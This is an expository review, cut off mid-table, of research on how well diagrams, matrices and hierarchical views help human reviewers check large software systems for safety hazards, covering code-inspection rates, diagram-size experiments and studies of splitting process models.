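# How far diagrams and visual tools let people review large software and AI systems for safety

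## What a safety review asks of a reader and of a diagram

In a safety review, people examine a system to decide whether it is safe enough to use. They start from a list of hazards, which are conditions that could lead to harm, such as a reactor staying on when it should shut down. For each hazard, they must establish that the system cannot produce it, or produces it rarely enough for the intended use. They work from requirements, source code, test records and, very often, drawings. The drawings include block diagrams of a system's parts and connections, state diagrams of its modes and the events that move it between them, tables of conditions and outputs, and, for neural networks, graphs of the steps between an input and an output. Some reviewers also receive a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough, which may also be presented as a drawing.

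Engineers make such drawings because large systems are too long to read. Whether a reviewer can rely on the drawing instead depends as much on where it came from as on the limits of human memory.

*Metaphor in Diagrams* (Blackwell, 1998) places diagrams midway on a range from text to pictures. The marks in a text are mostly arbitrary (the word "valve" looks nothing like a valve), while the layout of a picture follows the layout of the thing it shows. A diagram mixes the two. A line between two boxes corresponds to a real connection, but the reader has to know the convention to tell whether the line carries data, electric current or permission to act. Software has no physical shape for a diagram to resemble, so the diagram's designers choose their conventions freely, and a reader cannot check the diagram against a physical object.

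### Finding no fault, and showing that there is none

A reviewer who finds a fault knows that the system has one, but finding none could mean either that the system is sound or that the reviewer missed a fault.

A study of code review at the network company Cisco shows how hard it is to tell whether explanatory notes reduce defects or just keep reviewers from finding them. Over ten months, ending in 2006, 50 developers reviewed one another's changes, and SmartBear, the firm that sold them the review software, analysed 2,500 of the reviews. In about 15% of them, the developer who wrote the code had added explanatory notes beforehand, and those reviews found almost no defects. SmartBear's own summary, *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, published by AgileConnection, suggests that developers may have caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, or that the notes may have lulled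 reviewers into checking only that the code did what the notes said. SmartBear examined 300 annotated reviews and favoured the first explanation, because reviewers often argued with the notes and looked at other parts of the code. A blog post on the full study, *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, leans towards the second, and complains that SmartBear did not report how often reviewers found defects in the annotated lines. Without that figure, readers can't tell which explanation is right, because either could produce a defect count near zero.

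To show that a hazard cannot arise, a reviewer needs some reason to think that their reading covered every route to it. That is a claim about everything in the system, and text and diagrams differ most on such claims.

### Why a diagram can beat text

The standard account comes from Larkin and Simon's *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (1987). They call two representations informationally equivalent if a person could construct each from the other. The two are also computationally equivalent if every inference that is quick and easy to draw from one is as quick and easy to draw from the other. A list of sentences and a diagram can hold the same information but take very different amounts of work to use. Larkin and Simon divide that work into search (finding the relevant items), recognition (seeing that they match a rule the reader knows) and inference (drawing the conclusion).

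Their small example is a pulley problem, which in words goes roughly like this. Weight W1 hangs from the left end of a rope that passes over pulley A, and the right end of that rope helps hold up weight W2. Pulley A hangs from a second rope, which passes over pulley B, then under pulley C, and ends at the ceiling. Pulley B hangs from the ceiling, and pulley C also helps hold up W2. If nothing moves, how many times heavier than W1 is W2?

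The same problem as a sketch, with a letter for each stretch of rope that matters:

```
  ============= ceiling =============
            |               |
           (B)              |
          |   |             |
         x|   |y            |z
          |   |             |
         (A)  +-----(C)-----+
        |   |        |
       p|   |q       |s
        |   |        |
       W1   +---W2---+
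```

Solving the problem takes seven inferences in either version. Larkin and Simon turned the verbal version into a list of 25 formal items and counted how many a reader following a simple fixed rule would have to check at each step.

| Inference (taking W1 as 1) | List items checked |
|---|---|
| p alone holds W1, so p carries 1 | 25 |
| q is the same rope as p, so q carries 1 | 7 |
| x holds pulley A, so x carries 1 + 1 = 2 | 20 |
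| y is the same rope as x, so y carries 2 | 19 |
| z is the same rope as y, so z carries 2 | 14 |
| s hangs from pulley C, so s carries 2 + 2 = 4 | 22 |
| q and s alone hold W2, so W2 weighs 1 + 4 = 5 | 31 |

The total is 138. In the sketch, each step starts where the previous one ended or right beside it, and the reader has at most two neighbouring places to try. The two rows with the highest numbers are the ones that contain the word "alone". A reader of the list must go through all of it to be sure that no other rope holds W1, while a reader of the sketch can look at W1 and see only one rope. A safety reviewer faces the same kind of question when checking whether anything else can open a valve.

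Diagrams also help readers recognize things that text leaves implicit. Anyone who draws a line crossing two parallel lines can see the eight angles that result, even if the written description doesn't include them.

This analysis models a reader and assumes a rule for how attention moves. Larkin and Simon did not time people at the task. Their argument also requires that the drawing place together the things the reader will use together, which nothing guarantees, and that the reader know how to draw conclusions from that type of drawing. If a draughtsman leaves a rope out of the drawing, W1 still appears to hang from the ropes that remain.

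*Cognitive Factors in Programming with Diagrams*, by Blackwell, Whitley and colleagues, reviews experiments that compared diagrams with text and found mixed results. In one, students had to say which conditions trigger a given action, and they were faster and more accurate with flowcharts than with program-like text. Another compared nine formats for documenting programs. On most tasks, professional programmers did as well or better with terse structured text in plain sequence than with the other formats, but branching layouts helped when the task depended on the order of execution. A third tested LabVIEW, a programming language whose programs look like circuit diagrams. Readers took twice as long to answer questions from LabVIEW diagrams as from text.

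Some textual notations make it easy to work forward from conditions to the resulting action, while others make it easy to work backward from an action to the conditions that produce it. Much of a safety review involves working backward from a hazard to its possible causes, so a notation that works well for programmers may be less useful to reviewers.

### Working memory, chunks and load

The pulley list is hard to use partly because the reader must remember the tension in one rope while looking for the line that mentions the next. The reader holds that tension in working memory, which has a small capacity. In 1956 George Miller estimated the capacity at about seven chunks, where a chunk is a group of items that a person remembers as one unit. Nelson Cowan, in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), argued that Miller had meant seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device,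 and that the evidence supports a limit of three to five chunks.

What counts as one chunk depends on the person. Larkin and Simon give the example of an open file in chess, a run of vacant squares from one player's side towards the other's. A strong player sees one feature of the position, while a beginner sees several empty squares. An engineer who has seen a standard circuit many times can likewise take in a dozen boxes as one familiar thing, which a newcomer cannot do.

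A diagram can contain more than four boxes, because the limit applies only to what the reader has to remember while looking somewhere else. A task's cognitive load is the demand it makes on this limited memory. Fragmentation, the scattering of needed information over several views, increases the load. A view is whatever the reader sees at one time on one sheet or screen. Only experiments can settle how many elements (separately drawn items such as boxes, line segments and labels) people can cope with in a single view.

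### Modules and hidden decisions

Readers do chunking in their heads, but engineers can do something similar to the system itself. Abstraction means hiding detail that is irrelevant to the question at hand, as when one box marked "pump controller" stands for several thousand lines of code. A module is a part of the system that a person can study through its stated interface, without reading its internals.

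Only some ways of dividing a program produce modules in that sense. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two designs for a small indexing program. The program takes lines of text, makes every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. The conventional design has one module for each stage of processing (input, rotation, sorting and output) and a master control module that runs them in turn. These modules share tables in memory, so they all depend on details such as how four characters are packed into each memory word, and a programmer who changes the packing must change every module. In Parnas's alternative, only a storage module depends on how the characters are laid out in memory, and the other modules call it to get, say, the third character of the second word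 of line nine. A programmer who changes the packing then has to change only the storage module.

Parnas called this principle information hiding. Each module conceals one design decision, preferably one that is difficult or likely to change, and its interface reveals as little as possible about it. He claimed that this would let readers study the system "one module at a time". In the conventional design, a reader has to know something about the three stages before the output module to understand it. Parnas judged that this was not true of the alternative, but acknowledged that his judgement was subjective. He also gave no measurements to support his remark that flowcharts had been a useful abstraction for systems of up to some 5,000 to 10,000 instructions but were not sufficient beyond that.

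Good modules let a reviewer answer more questions by reading a single module, but many hazards raise questions that require looking at several modules together. Suppose one module reports a temperature in Celsius and another treats it as Fahrenheit. Each may be correct by its own description, so a reviewer who reads them one at a time will pass both. Blackwell and colleagues call this kind of relation a hidden dependency, meaning that one component depends on another in a way the notation does not fully show.

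Parnas also noted that his two designs could become the same program once a machine had assembled them. This matters to anyone who reviews from drawings, because the module boundaries belong to the descriptions people use to understand and change the program, and the version that runs need not preserve them.

### Where the diagram came from

A diagram's fidelity is how closely it matches the behaviour of the running system it depicts. A diagram can relate to its system in three ways, and each gives a reviewer different grounds for trust.

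Sometimes engineers generate the system from the diagram. In a visual programming language, the programmer draws on the screen, and software translates the drawing into ordinary program text or runs it directly. The diagram then matches the system closely, though the reviewer has to trust that software. The drawback is size, because a drawing that fully determines a program has to contain as much detail as the program.

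A tool may instead extract the diagram from the system, by analysing the finished code or recording the system as it runs. Anyone can repeat the extraction after a change, so the diagram need not go out of date. But the tool's designers decided what the diagram leaves out, and a recording shows only what the system did while it was being recorded.

The most familiar kind of diagram is one that someone drew separately from the code, working from memory or intention. Blackwell and colleagues note that programmers constantly make such informal sketches, for themselves and while talking to others. A sketch may be the clearest of the three kinds to read. But nothing updates it when the code changes, so someone must compare it with the code to find out whether it is still accurate, and that comparison is itself a review.

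### The cost of reading everything

Reviewers can read the code instead of trusting a drawing. The classic figures for doing so come from Fagan's 1976 IBM paper, *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, which describes inspection by a team of four: a moderator, the designer, the coder and a tester. For systems software, each member first studies the code alone at about 125 lines an hour, and then the team goes through it together at about 150 lines an hour. Fagan limited meetings to two hours, and to two a day, because teams find fewer errors as they tire.

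Reviewers can inspect simpler software faster. At the insurer Aetna, a team inspected the code of a business program at 539 statements an hour. Inspections of the program's design and code found 82% of all the errors discovered up to six months into use, and unit testing found the rest. The percentage excludes errors that nobody had noticed by then.

Based on the Cisco study, SmartBear advises reviewing 200 to 400 lines at a time, no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* reports that reviewers who exceeded 450 lines an hour found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases. The same post reports that reviewers found no defects in 61% of 300 sampled reviews, and that the study had no control group. SmartBear counted any code change that would not have happened without the review as a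 defect.

For a million lines of systems software, Fagan's rates give

4 × (1,000,000 / 125 + 1,000,000 / 150) ≈ 58,700 person-hours

before anyone corrects an error. At four hours of meetings a day, the meetings alone would occupy one team for about 1,670 working days, or more than six years. A single reviewer at 400 lines an hour would need 2,500 hours, which is far less but still more than a year of full-time reading, at a pace that nobody keeps up all day. Many teams working in parallel would shorten the calendar. Each would then know only its own share of the code, and the global questions would fall between them.

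### Three tests

Reviewers who want to use a drawing as evidence of safety can test whether people can use it to answer the review's questions correctly in the time they have, whether it matches the system, and whether people find important faults by reading it.

A diagram that passes one test may fail another. A tidy sketch of last year's design is easy to read but wrong about the current system. A complete drawing generated along with the code may match it exactly, yet contain so much that no one can understand it.

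Studies of review leave the last test open more often than the others, because they tend to count defects without assessing what harm the defects could do. Mäntylä and Lassenius, in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified 388 defects from nine industrial reviews and 371 from 23 student reviews. They found that 75% had no effect on the visible functioning of the software, and that correcting these made the code easier to understand and modify. Such corrections help the next reader and may help the next safety review, but a reviewer could make hundreds of them without reducing any listed hazard. It would be more informative to plant faults that would cause a listed hazard, without telling the readers where they are, and count how many the readers catch.

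## How many elements people can read in one diagram

When Scott Kim and Warren Robinett gave a talk about a visual machine language they had invented, the computer scientist Peter Deutsch objected that a screen has room for no more than 50 visual primitives at once. "How are you going to write an operating system?" he asked. Fred Lakin, who also worked on visual languages, named this the Deutsch limit. The story comes from *Visual Programming*, a question-and-answer page whose compiler was not convinced that text is free of a similar limit. Deutsch's remark was a quip, and he offered no measurement and did not define a primitive.

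His remark also confuses the number of items that fit on a screen with the number a person can take in. Better hardware has raised the first number. *Exploring the Limits of Complexity* (Yoghourdjian, Archambault and colleagues, 2018), a survey of graph-reading experiments, describes a test in which Yost and North increased the display from 2 megapixels to 32 and showed 20 times as much data. People took three times as long, and their accuracy fell only from 95% to 92%. But those tasks were simple searches and comparisons, and the survey warns against assuming that the result carries over to networks, where the reader has to follow connections.

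### Counting elements

Setting a limit on how many elements people can read in one diagram requires a way to count them. Nickerson (1994), in *Visual programming*, proposed counting graphic tokens and measuring token density, so that people could compare diagrams with each other and with text. Störrle (2016), in *On the impact of size to the understanding of UML diagrams*, still found no generally accepted measure of a diagram's size and had to define one. (UML, the Unified Modeling Language, is a standard family of diagram types for describing software.) He counts every shape, every straight segment of a line and every free-standing label. A box and its name count as one element, as do a line segment and its arrowhead. A line with one bend counts as two elements.

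By this rule the following drawing has nine elements: three boxes, five line segments and one note.

```
  +--------+              +-------+
  | Sensor |------------->| Valve |
  +--------+              +-------+
      |                       ^
      |      +-------+        |
      +----->| Alarm |--------+
             +-------+
                      checked weekly
```

Five drawings of this size on one screen would nearly reach Deutsch's 50.

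Bends add to the count, so an untidy drawing has a higher count than a tidy drawing of the same thing. One of Störrle's test diagrams has 28 elements in its good layout and 31 in its bad one. He also tried two measures that gave more weight to complicated symbols or to diagram types with a larger vocabulary. All three measures were almost perfectly correlated across 38 diagrams (the lowest pairwise correlation was 0.967), so he kept the plain count.

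### Tracing a path through a network

Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested the limit directly in *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective*. They showed 22 people with a background in computer science a series of node-link diagrams, which draw a network's items as points and its relations as lines. Each diagram had two orange nodes on opposite sides, and participants had to find the shortest path between them and say how many nodes lay along it. The right answer was always between one and six, and participants could also answer "unsure".

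The 42 networks had 25 to 175 nodes, in steps of 25, with two, four or six links for every node. The researchers generated them with a standard model that produces a few heavily connected hubs, which many real networks also have. A layout program arranged the networks, and participants viewed them on a 22-inch monitor. Participants could not zoom, click or highlight anything. When a few began to trace routes with the mouse pointer, the researchers asked them to stop.

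At each density, the table gives the smallest size at which more than half of the answers were wrong or "unsure".

| Links per node | Nodes | Links | Nodes and links together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| 4 | 75 | 300 | 375 |
| 6 | 50 | 300 | 350 |

At six links per node and 75 nodes or more, people gave the right answer about one time in six, no better than rolling a die. Yoghourdjian and colleagues conclude that the task is reasonable only below 100 nodes in sparse networks and up to 50 in denser ones. The second limit is high given their own results, because at six links per node most answers were already wrong at 50 nodes.

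An "unsure" answer does less damage in a review than a confident mistake, because it at least alerts someone to look again. The degrees of freedom that the researchers report for their correlations imply that people answered "unsure" in 300 of 924 trials, including 145 of the 308 trials on the densest networks. Of those 308 trials, 220 used networks with 75 nodes or more, and people got roughly 37 of the 220 right. Even if all 145 "unsure" answers came from these larger networks, about 38 answers were definite but wrong. If some came from smaller networks, there were more wrong answers. So when people gave a number for the larger networks, they were right at best about half the time.

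### Why effort fell on the hardest items

The researchers also measured mental effort by recording electrical activity in the brain, pupil size and heart rate variability. They combined accuracy, answering time and rated difficulty into one hardness score for each drawing. Pupil size and most of the brain measures rose with hardness at first, then fell on the hardest drawings. People's own ratings of difficulty rose with the number of nodes, with a correlation of 0.71.

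Yoghourdjian and colleagues conjecture that the fall occurred because people gave up. The researchers had left trials answered "unsure" out of this analysis, so the fall appears among people who still gave a number. These people may have stopped searching and guessed.

The brain recordings alone would not show that people gave up on the dense drawings, because the recordings are noisy and the analysis used only the last five seconds before each answer. Someone who worked hard for a minute and then settled on a number might look relaxed by then. The pupil data are stronger evidence because the researchers took the peak over the whole task. Dense drawings also darken the screen a little, which should widen the pupil rather than narrow it. Giving up is still an inference, though a plausible one. If it is right, a completed checklist may not mean that someone read carefully.

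In the same experiment, the numbers of links, nodes and crossings in the whole drawing each accounted for about 70% of the variation in hardness, while the length and straightness of the shortest path predicted it poorly. An earlier study by Ware and colleagues had found the reverse, but on sparse networks of 42 nodes, where 93% of answers were correct. Yoghourdjian and colleagues suggest that people in the easy task saw the right path quickly, so only its features mattered, while people in the hard task had to examine many wrong paths. Irrelevant lines around a simple route therefore make it harder for a reviewer to follow.

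### Answering questions about content

Störrle's experiment is closer to ordinary engineering work. He reanalysed data from 78 people, nearly all of them students. They were bachelor's and master's students in Denmark and a small group of elite graduate students and staff in Germany. The 18 original diagrams came from three software projects that student teams had worked on for twelve weeks. They were class diagrams (the kinds of object in a program and their relations), state diagrams and sequence diagrams (messages in order of time). Each had a good and a bad layout, making 36 diagrams, all trimmed to fit on a questionnaire page. Each person received up to nine diagrams, with ten questions about the content of each.

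He then fitted a straight line to the average scores:

score out of ten = 7.214 − 0.01366 × number of elements

| Elements | Calculation | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.214 − 0.273 | 6.9 |
| 52 | 7.214 − 0.710 | 6.5 |
| 140 | 7.214 − 1.912 | 5.3 |

The fitted line predicts one fewer correct answer in ten for about every 73 elements added, with no sharp drop at 50 elements or any other size. Having seven times as many elements lowers the score by less than two answers in ten. The correlation between size and score was −0.423, so size accounts for only about 18% of the variation in scores between diagrams. Even at 20 elements, the line predicts that readers will miss three answers in ten, which may be partly because about a fifth of the questions went unanswered.

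To turn the line into advice, Störrle took the median score of 6.5 as his target and solved for size:

(7.214 − 6.5) / 0.01366 ≈ 52.3

He then allowed for some spread around that value and shifted the range downwards because the scores bunch towards the top of the scale. He therefore recommended 30 to 60 elements when no more specific information is available.

The figure of 52 elements is weaker support than it looks because it mostly reflects the sizes of the diagrams in the sample. A line fitted in the usual way always passes through the average size and the average score. Störrle gives 6.5 as both the average and the median score, so solving for the size at which the line reaches 6.5 returns roughly the average size of the diagrams he used. If they had averaged 100 elements and followed the same line, the average score would have been about 5.8, and the same method would have given 100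 as the recommended size. The downward slope is still evidence that readers' scores fall as diagrams get larger.

The advice on diagram size is harmless and probably helpful as a habit for people drawing diagrams. Many engineers already work near the recommended range. Störrle examined 810 class diagrams in a public collection and found that half had between 22 and 59 elements, even without counting line segments. He also says that larger diagrams are sometimes the right choice, for instance when readers need a complete overview.

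### The more expert readers

Störrle also split his participants by expertise. The correlation between diagram size and score was −0.494 among the less expert and 0.018, or almost zero, among the more expert. The experts rated larger diagrams as less clear, like everyone else, but their scores did not fall.

He suggests that experts have learned a way of processing diagrams that lets them cope. This is consistent with chunking, as seen in strong chess players. It's also good news for safety review, which experienced people do. But the paper does not define the exact line between the two groups, and the most expert of its three original groups had only 11 members, so a modest decline could have gone unnoticed. The largest diagrams had roughly 150 elements, so the result doesn't show how well experts would read one with 500.

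### Fifty of what?

Deutsch gave a figure of 50 primitives, Yoghourdjian and colleagues found that people began to fail at 50 nodes in the densest networks, and Störrle arrived at 52 elements. These figures are similar, but they are counts of different things, so they don't confirm a single limit. A network of 50 nodes with six links per node has 350 elements by Störrle's count. One of his diagrams has 63 elements: 18 shapes, 25 line segments and 20 labels. The smallest network in the path experiment, with 25 nodes and 50 links, had 75 elements, and pilot tests had shown that people were most accurate at that size.

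Measured in the same unit, people managed the path task on drawings far larger than the UML advice allows, but beyond that size their performance collapsed. On the UML diagrams, performance declined gradually from the start. The most likely explanation is that the tasks differ. To answer a question about content, such as which messages an object receives, a reader finds the right place and reads what is next to it. Extra elements elsewhere lengthen the search but don't change the answer. To find the shortest path, a reader must compare routes and remember the best one so far. Every added link may create a shorter route, so missing one can make the answer wrong.

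Other differences may contribute. UML boxes have meaningful names, which help readers keep their place, and the two groups of readers had different training. Nobody has tested the same people on both tasks with the same diagrams, so the explanation is likely but not established.

Safety reviewers ask both sorts of question. They may be able to answer "What does this valve do when the sensor fails?" from one part of a drawing, but "Can any failure elsewhere hold this valve open?" requires tracing routes through it. This is harder than the laboratory task in one respect, because if the answer is no, the reviewer has to rule out every route instead of finding one.

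### Matrices

An adjacency matrix shows the same network without lines. Each item has a row and a column, and a mark in a cell means the item in the row acts on the item in the column. The matrix for the sensor, valve and alarm looks like this.

| From ↓ to → | Sensor | Valve | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | | ● | ● |
| Valve | | | |
| Alarm | | ● | |

A reader can find everything that acts directly on the valve by reading down one column of the matrix. The column has two marks, and its empty cells show that the drawing contains no others. In a crowded node-link diagram, the reader would have to check every line that comes near the valve. Links also can't tangle in a matrix. A matrix for 100 items has 10,000 cells whether there are 200 links or 3,600.

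However, following a path is awkward. The reader starts at the sensor's row, finds the mark under "Alarm", moves to the alarm's row, and finds the mark under "Valve". A six-step path takes six such searches, and the reader must remember the earlier steps.

*A Comparison of the Readability of Graphs Using Node-Link and Matrix-Based Representations*, by Ghoniem, Fekete and Castagliola, compared the two formats on seven basic tasks, with networks of up to 100 nodes and 3,600 links. That is 36 links per node, six times the highest density in the path experiment. Above about 20 nodes, people did better with matrices on most of the tasks. However, they did better with node-link diagrams when finding paths, which stayed very difficult in matrices at every density. Participants could highlight a node's neighbours by hovering over it, so the results apply to interactive tools rather than static pictures.

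Engineers already use such matrices, called design structure matrices, to model processes and predict how changing one part of a product will affect others. *Matrices or node link diagrams* reports experiments with product models that confirmed earlier comparisons of the two formats. A matrix is a good way for safety reviewers to check every direct connection. It does not help them follow paths, which people fail to do in large node-link diagrams and find even harder in a matrix.

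### Highlighting and filtering

A tool can help readers by highlighting a few elements, such as one node's links in a tangle, while keeping the rest in view. Highlighting works only if people can select what they want. In *Developing and evaluating quilts for the depiction of large layered graphs*, which compared node-link diagrams and matrices with a third, more compact format, the researchers reminded their 24 participants that they could always click on nodes, because links are hard to click where the lines are dense.

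Filtering removes elements from the view. Since the total number of links and crossings predicted difficulty so well, removing irrelevant ones should help a great deal. But the reader must trust the rule that removed them. A filter that hides "minor" connections may hide the one that matters, and the remaining diagram won't show that anything is missing. Splitting a diagram into levels is a related remedy with its own drawbacks.

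If the network exists as data, a simple search program will find the shortest path exactly, or list everything that can reach the valve, in well under a second at these sizes. Yoghourdjian and colleagues excluded such help because they wanted to measure unaided perception, but a safety reviewer has no reason to exclude it. Instead of tracing lines, the reviewer can decide which paths to search for and judge whether the links in the data match the real system. Search helps most with drawings that nobody could read whole, which can include graphs of a language model's internal steps.

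Studies of tools like these can give a misleading idea of how much people can read. Yoghourdjian, Archambault and colleagues reviewed 152 experiments and found 24 that used networks of more than 500 nodes, some of them very large. Twenty of the 24 tested tools for extracting parts of the network, and participants mostly saw only a portion at a time. Authors often did not report how many nodes were visible at once. If a study reports that users explored a network of 10,000 nodes, they may have seen only 30 at a time.

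The typical experiment was far smaller, with a median of 49.5 nodes and 73 links. Sizes clustered at 20, 50 and 100 nodes, which, according to the survey, suggests that experimenters picked round numbers rather than testing where people begin to fail.

Research from 2025 has not changed this much. *Visual Network Analysis in Immersive Environments* (2025), a survey of work on three-dimensional and virtual-reality displays, covers 59 papers with user studies and finds only one investigation that focused on how large a network can get. In that one, Ware and Mitchell had people trace paths in stereoscopic 3D, and errors rose in a straight line as the number of links outgrew the number of nodes. Other recent experiments have used small networks or asked about something else:

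- In *A Comparative Study of Scanpath Models in Graph-Based Visualization* (2025), which concerns where people look as they read, the networks had three or six nodes. One "hard" question had readers count the people who shared a birthplace and had a link to somebody arrested more than twice.
- *Exploring MLLMs Perception of Network Visualization Principles* (2025) used networks of 10, 25 and 50 nodes, but the subject was the perception of layout principles, not content.
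- *What Makes a Visualization Image Complex?* (2025) includes 189 node-link diagrams, but measures how complex they look. A drawing can look simple and still mislead.

### Reading a drawing and finding a fault in it

No one in these experiments looked for a safety fault. The researchers marked every answer against the diagram, so they treated the diagram as correct. If the alarm can open the valve but the person who drew the diagram left out the line between them, a participant who answered that only the sensor acts on the valve would still get full marks. A reviewer who reached the same conclusion would miss a hazard.

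The participants also knew what to look for, because they were given two orange nodes or ten printed questions. A reviewer has to think of the question first, and needs to know what the system should do as well as what the diagram shows. Without that knowledge, a reviewer could trace every path correctly and not realize that one of them should not exist.

The experiments give limits for reading a single diagram, which is only one part of a review, and those limits may not apply to the whole review. On Störrle's trend line, splitting a 140-element diagram into three equal parts would gain a reader about 1.3 more correct answers out of ten on each part. His data don't show whether the same reader would still notice a hazard that runs through all three parts, because every question he asked was about a single diagram.

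## What hierarchy adds and what it costs

Engineers usually arrange a large diagram as a hierarchy and seldom cut it into equal parts. The top view has a few boxes, each of which opens into a more detailed view. A flat diagram shows all the detail in one view.

Many of the experiments on splitting diagrams into hierarchies come from business process modelling, in which analysts draw an organisation's tasks and the order in which people may do them. Modellers call a box that opens into a smaller diagram a sub-process. Figl, Koschmider and Kriglstein (2013), in *Visualising Process Model Hierarchies*, give two reasons for using sub-processes. A large single diagram can cause "map shock", a feeling of being overwhelmed that discourages people from working with it, and a published guideline recommends splitting any process diagram of more than 50 elements to reduce errors. They also cite a study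 which found that companies typically use at least three levels, though the experiments support this practice less clearly than its popularity would suggest.

### Two opposing effects

Zugal, Pinggera and colleagues (2012), in *Assessing the impact of hierarchy on model understandability*, found that earlier experiments contradicted one another, with some finding that splitting a diagram made it harder to understand. They proposed that splitting has two opposing effects. Abstraction lowers cognitive load because a closed box hides irrelevant detail and its label lets the reader treat the contents as one unit, but fragmentation raises the load because the reader has to remember one view while reading another.

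Suppose the top view of a leak-protection system looks like this:

```
  +-------------+     +------------+     +---------------+
  | Detect leak |---->| Shut valve |---->| Call operator |
  +-------------+     +------------+     +---------------+
```

A reader can tell from this view alone whether the system tries to shut the valve before it calls the operator. In a flat drawing of thirty small steps, the reader would first have to work out which steps belong to shutting the valve.

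Suppose the reader wants to know whether the system always tests the valve's motor before it dials the operator's number. The motor test is inside "Shut valve" and the dialling is inside "Call operator", so the reader has to open both boxes and then return to the top view for the order. The top view shows "Shut valve" first, but the answer is still no if the motor test is optional, because the system can then shut the valve without it. A flat drawing would show the path that skips the motor test on the same sheet as the dialling.

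On this account, whether a hierarchy helps depends on what the reader wants to find out. The diagram's size also matters, because splitting a small diagram hides little detail but still makes the reader switch between views.

### Flat and split versions of the same process

The most direct test is to give some people a flat diagram and others a split version of it. In *Modularity in Process Models* (2008), Reijers and Mendling did this with 28 consultants, who answered questions about the order of tasks in two real processes of more than 100 tasks each. The consultants understood the split version better for the second process, but there was no significant difference for the first. Turetken, Dikici and colleagues (2019) report in *The Influence of Using Collapsed Sub-processes and Groups on the Understandability* that Reijers and Mendling attributed the differing results to the second model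 having more sub-processes, and concluded only that modularity "appears to have a positive connection with process understanding".

Their caution was sensible, because two processes differ in many ways besides the number of sub-processes. Because their results were mixed, they also suggested that the effect of splitting a model depends on whether a question concerns one part of it or several.

Turetken and colleagues ran a larger comparison and got the opposite result. They tested 60 employees of a large company and 140 graduate students on diagrams of two of the company's processes, with 133 and 122 nodes. Each process came in three forms: flat, flat with outlines drawn around related tasks, and split into 15 or 14 sub-processes. Half the participants read the diagrams on A3 paper and half on a screen, where a sub-process popped up when the reader pointed at its box. Everyone answered nine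 questions about each process. Participants understood the processes best from flat diagrams on paper, with or without the outlines.

Fragmentation alone does not easily explain this result. For each process, three of the nine questions needed only the top view and three needed only one sub-process, so by Zugal and colleagues' account most should have suited the split version. Printing the diagrams on paper may have mattered, because an A3 sheet was large enough to keep them legible, while the 15 sub-processes, printed six to a sheet, filled three more sheets that readers had to search.

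The flat diagrams had more than twice as many nodes as the 50-element guideline allows, even without counting lines. A diagram can therefore be well over the recommended size and still be easier to use whole than in pieces. This only helps while the whole diagram fits legibly on one sheet. A system with tens of thousands of elements has no legible flat version, so the choice is how to split it.

The depth of the hierarchy may also matter. Turetken and colleagues describe a family of experiments on state diagrams by Cruz-Lemus and others, in which hierarchy had little or no consistent effect but understanding worsened as the nesting deepened. They add that two later studies confirmed the finding about depth. Figl and colleagues cite the same experiments as evidence that splitting is generally beneficial, so both one-line summaries warrant caution.

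The quality of the split also matters. In another experiment that Turetken and colleagues review, Johannsen and others compared models that met five conditions for good decomposition with models that broke some of them. People understood the models that met all five better. The experiment had no flat version, so it did not test whether a good split is better than no split.

### Hierarchical views of software architecture

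In *The Impact of Hierarchies on the Architecture-level Software Understandability*, Stevanetic, Javed and Zdun (2015) of the University of Vienna gave three groups the source code of a large software system and a drawing of its components. One group's drawing showed the components at every level of the hierarchy, another's showed only those at the lowest level, and the third's showed only those at the highest. Participants then answered questions by finding the relevant elements. The group with the full hierarchy found more of the correct elements and picked fewer wrong ones.

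The Vienna experiment had a better result for hierarchy than the process experiments did, but it made a different comparison. A flat process diagram contains the same tasks as the split version. In the Vienna experiment, people with only the highest level lacked the detail, and people with only the lowest level lacked the grouping. The drawings were not informationally equivalent, in Larkin and Simon's terms, so the hierarchy group may have done better because its drawing contained more information. The participants also had the code, so they could use a drawing as an index to it. The experiment is good evidence that reviewers should get all the levels when a hierarchy exists, but weaker evidence that arranging a fixed set of facts in levels makes them easier to understand.

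Stevanetic and Zdun (2014) offer some guidance for reviewers who can have only one level. They compared three drawings of one system at different levels of detail, and people understood the system best when each component matched one relevant function. A coarser drawing put several functions in one component, and a finer one split a function across many. For a safety review, the relevant functions are those that can cause or prevent a hazard, and an architect who drew the components for programmers may have divided the system differently.

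*Hierarchical Software Landscape Visualization for System Comprehension* (Fittkau, Krause and Hasselbring) compared a flat and a hierarchical map of 140 applications, based on Kiel University's computer systems. The hierarchical map put servers into named systems and folded identical servers into closed boxes. Twenty-nine students each used one of the maps for five tasks worth a total of 22 points. Students averaged 17.1 points with the flat map and 19.5 with the hierarchical one, a statistically significant difference. Both groups took about 23 and a half minutes.

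Part of that gain came from how the maps drew connections, not from hierarchy. In one task, students had to rank the busiest connections. The hierarchical map drew busy connections as thicker lines, which would have helped on a flat map too. The flat map printed a number beside each line, and some of the numbers overlapped.

In another task, students had to name the applications that ran on more than one server, which were inside the closed boxes. Students with the hierarchical map often searched the whole landscape for duplicates, found none, and only then thought of looking at the boxes. They scored about as well as the other group but took longer. They knew duplicates existed because they had been told there were eight. A reviewer without that information might have stopped after the first search and reported no duplicates.

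The last task was the closest to a safety review and the only one about how a failure spreads. Other applications needed the LDAP application to check logins, and students had to work out what else would fail if it failed. Both groups found it on the map and followed the lines back to the applications that depended on it. They scored about the same, so hierarchy made little difference on this task.

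### Local and global questions

A local question can be answered from one module, while a global question needs several. Schreiber, Abbad-Andaloussi and Weber (2024), in *On the cognitive and behavioral effects of abstraction and fragmentation*, used eye tracking to measure the difference. Their 46 participants were mostly researchers and students, and 18 had no experience of business process management. The diagram of how a port handles shipping containers had 41 activities in six fragments, and the screen showed only one file at a time.

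Each participant judged eight statements about pairs of activities. Four were about activities in the same fragment, and the other four were global, meaning the activities were in different fragments. One global statement was that someone must drive the container to the scanning platform before attaching a motion sensor.

The researchers also used the eye tracker to divide the time into search and inference. They counted time as search until a participant had looked at both activities, and after that as inference, the work of deciding how the activities were related.

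| Average per statement | Local | Global |
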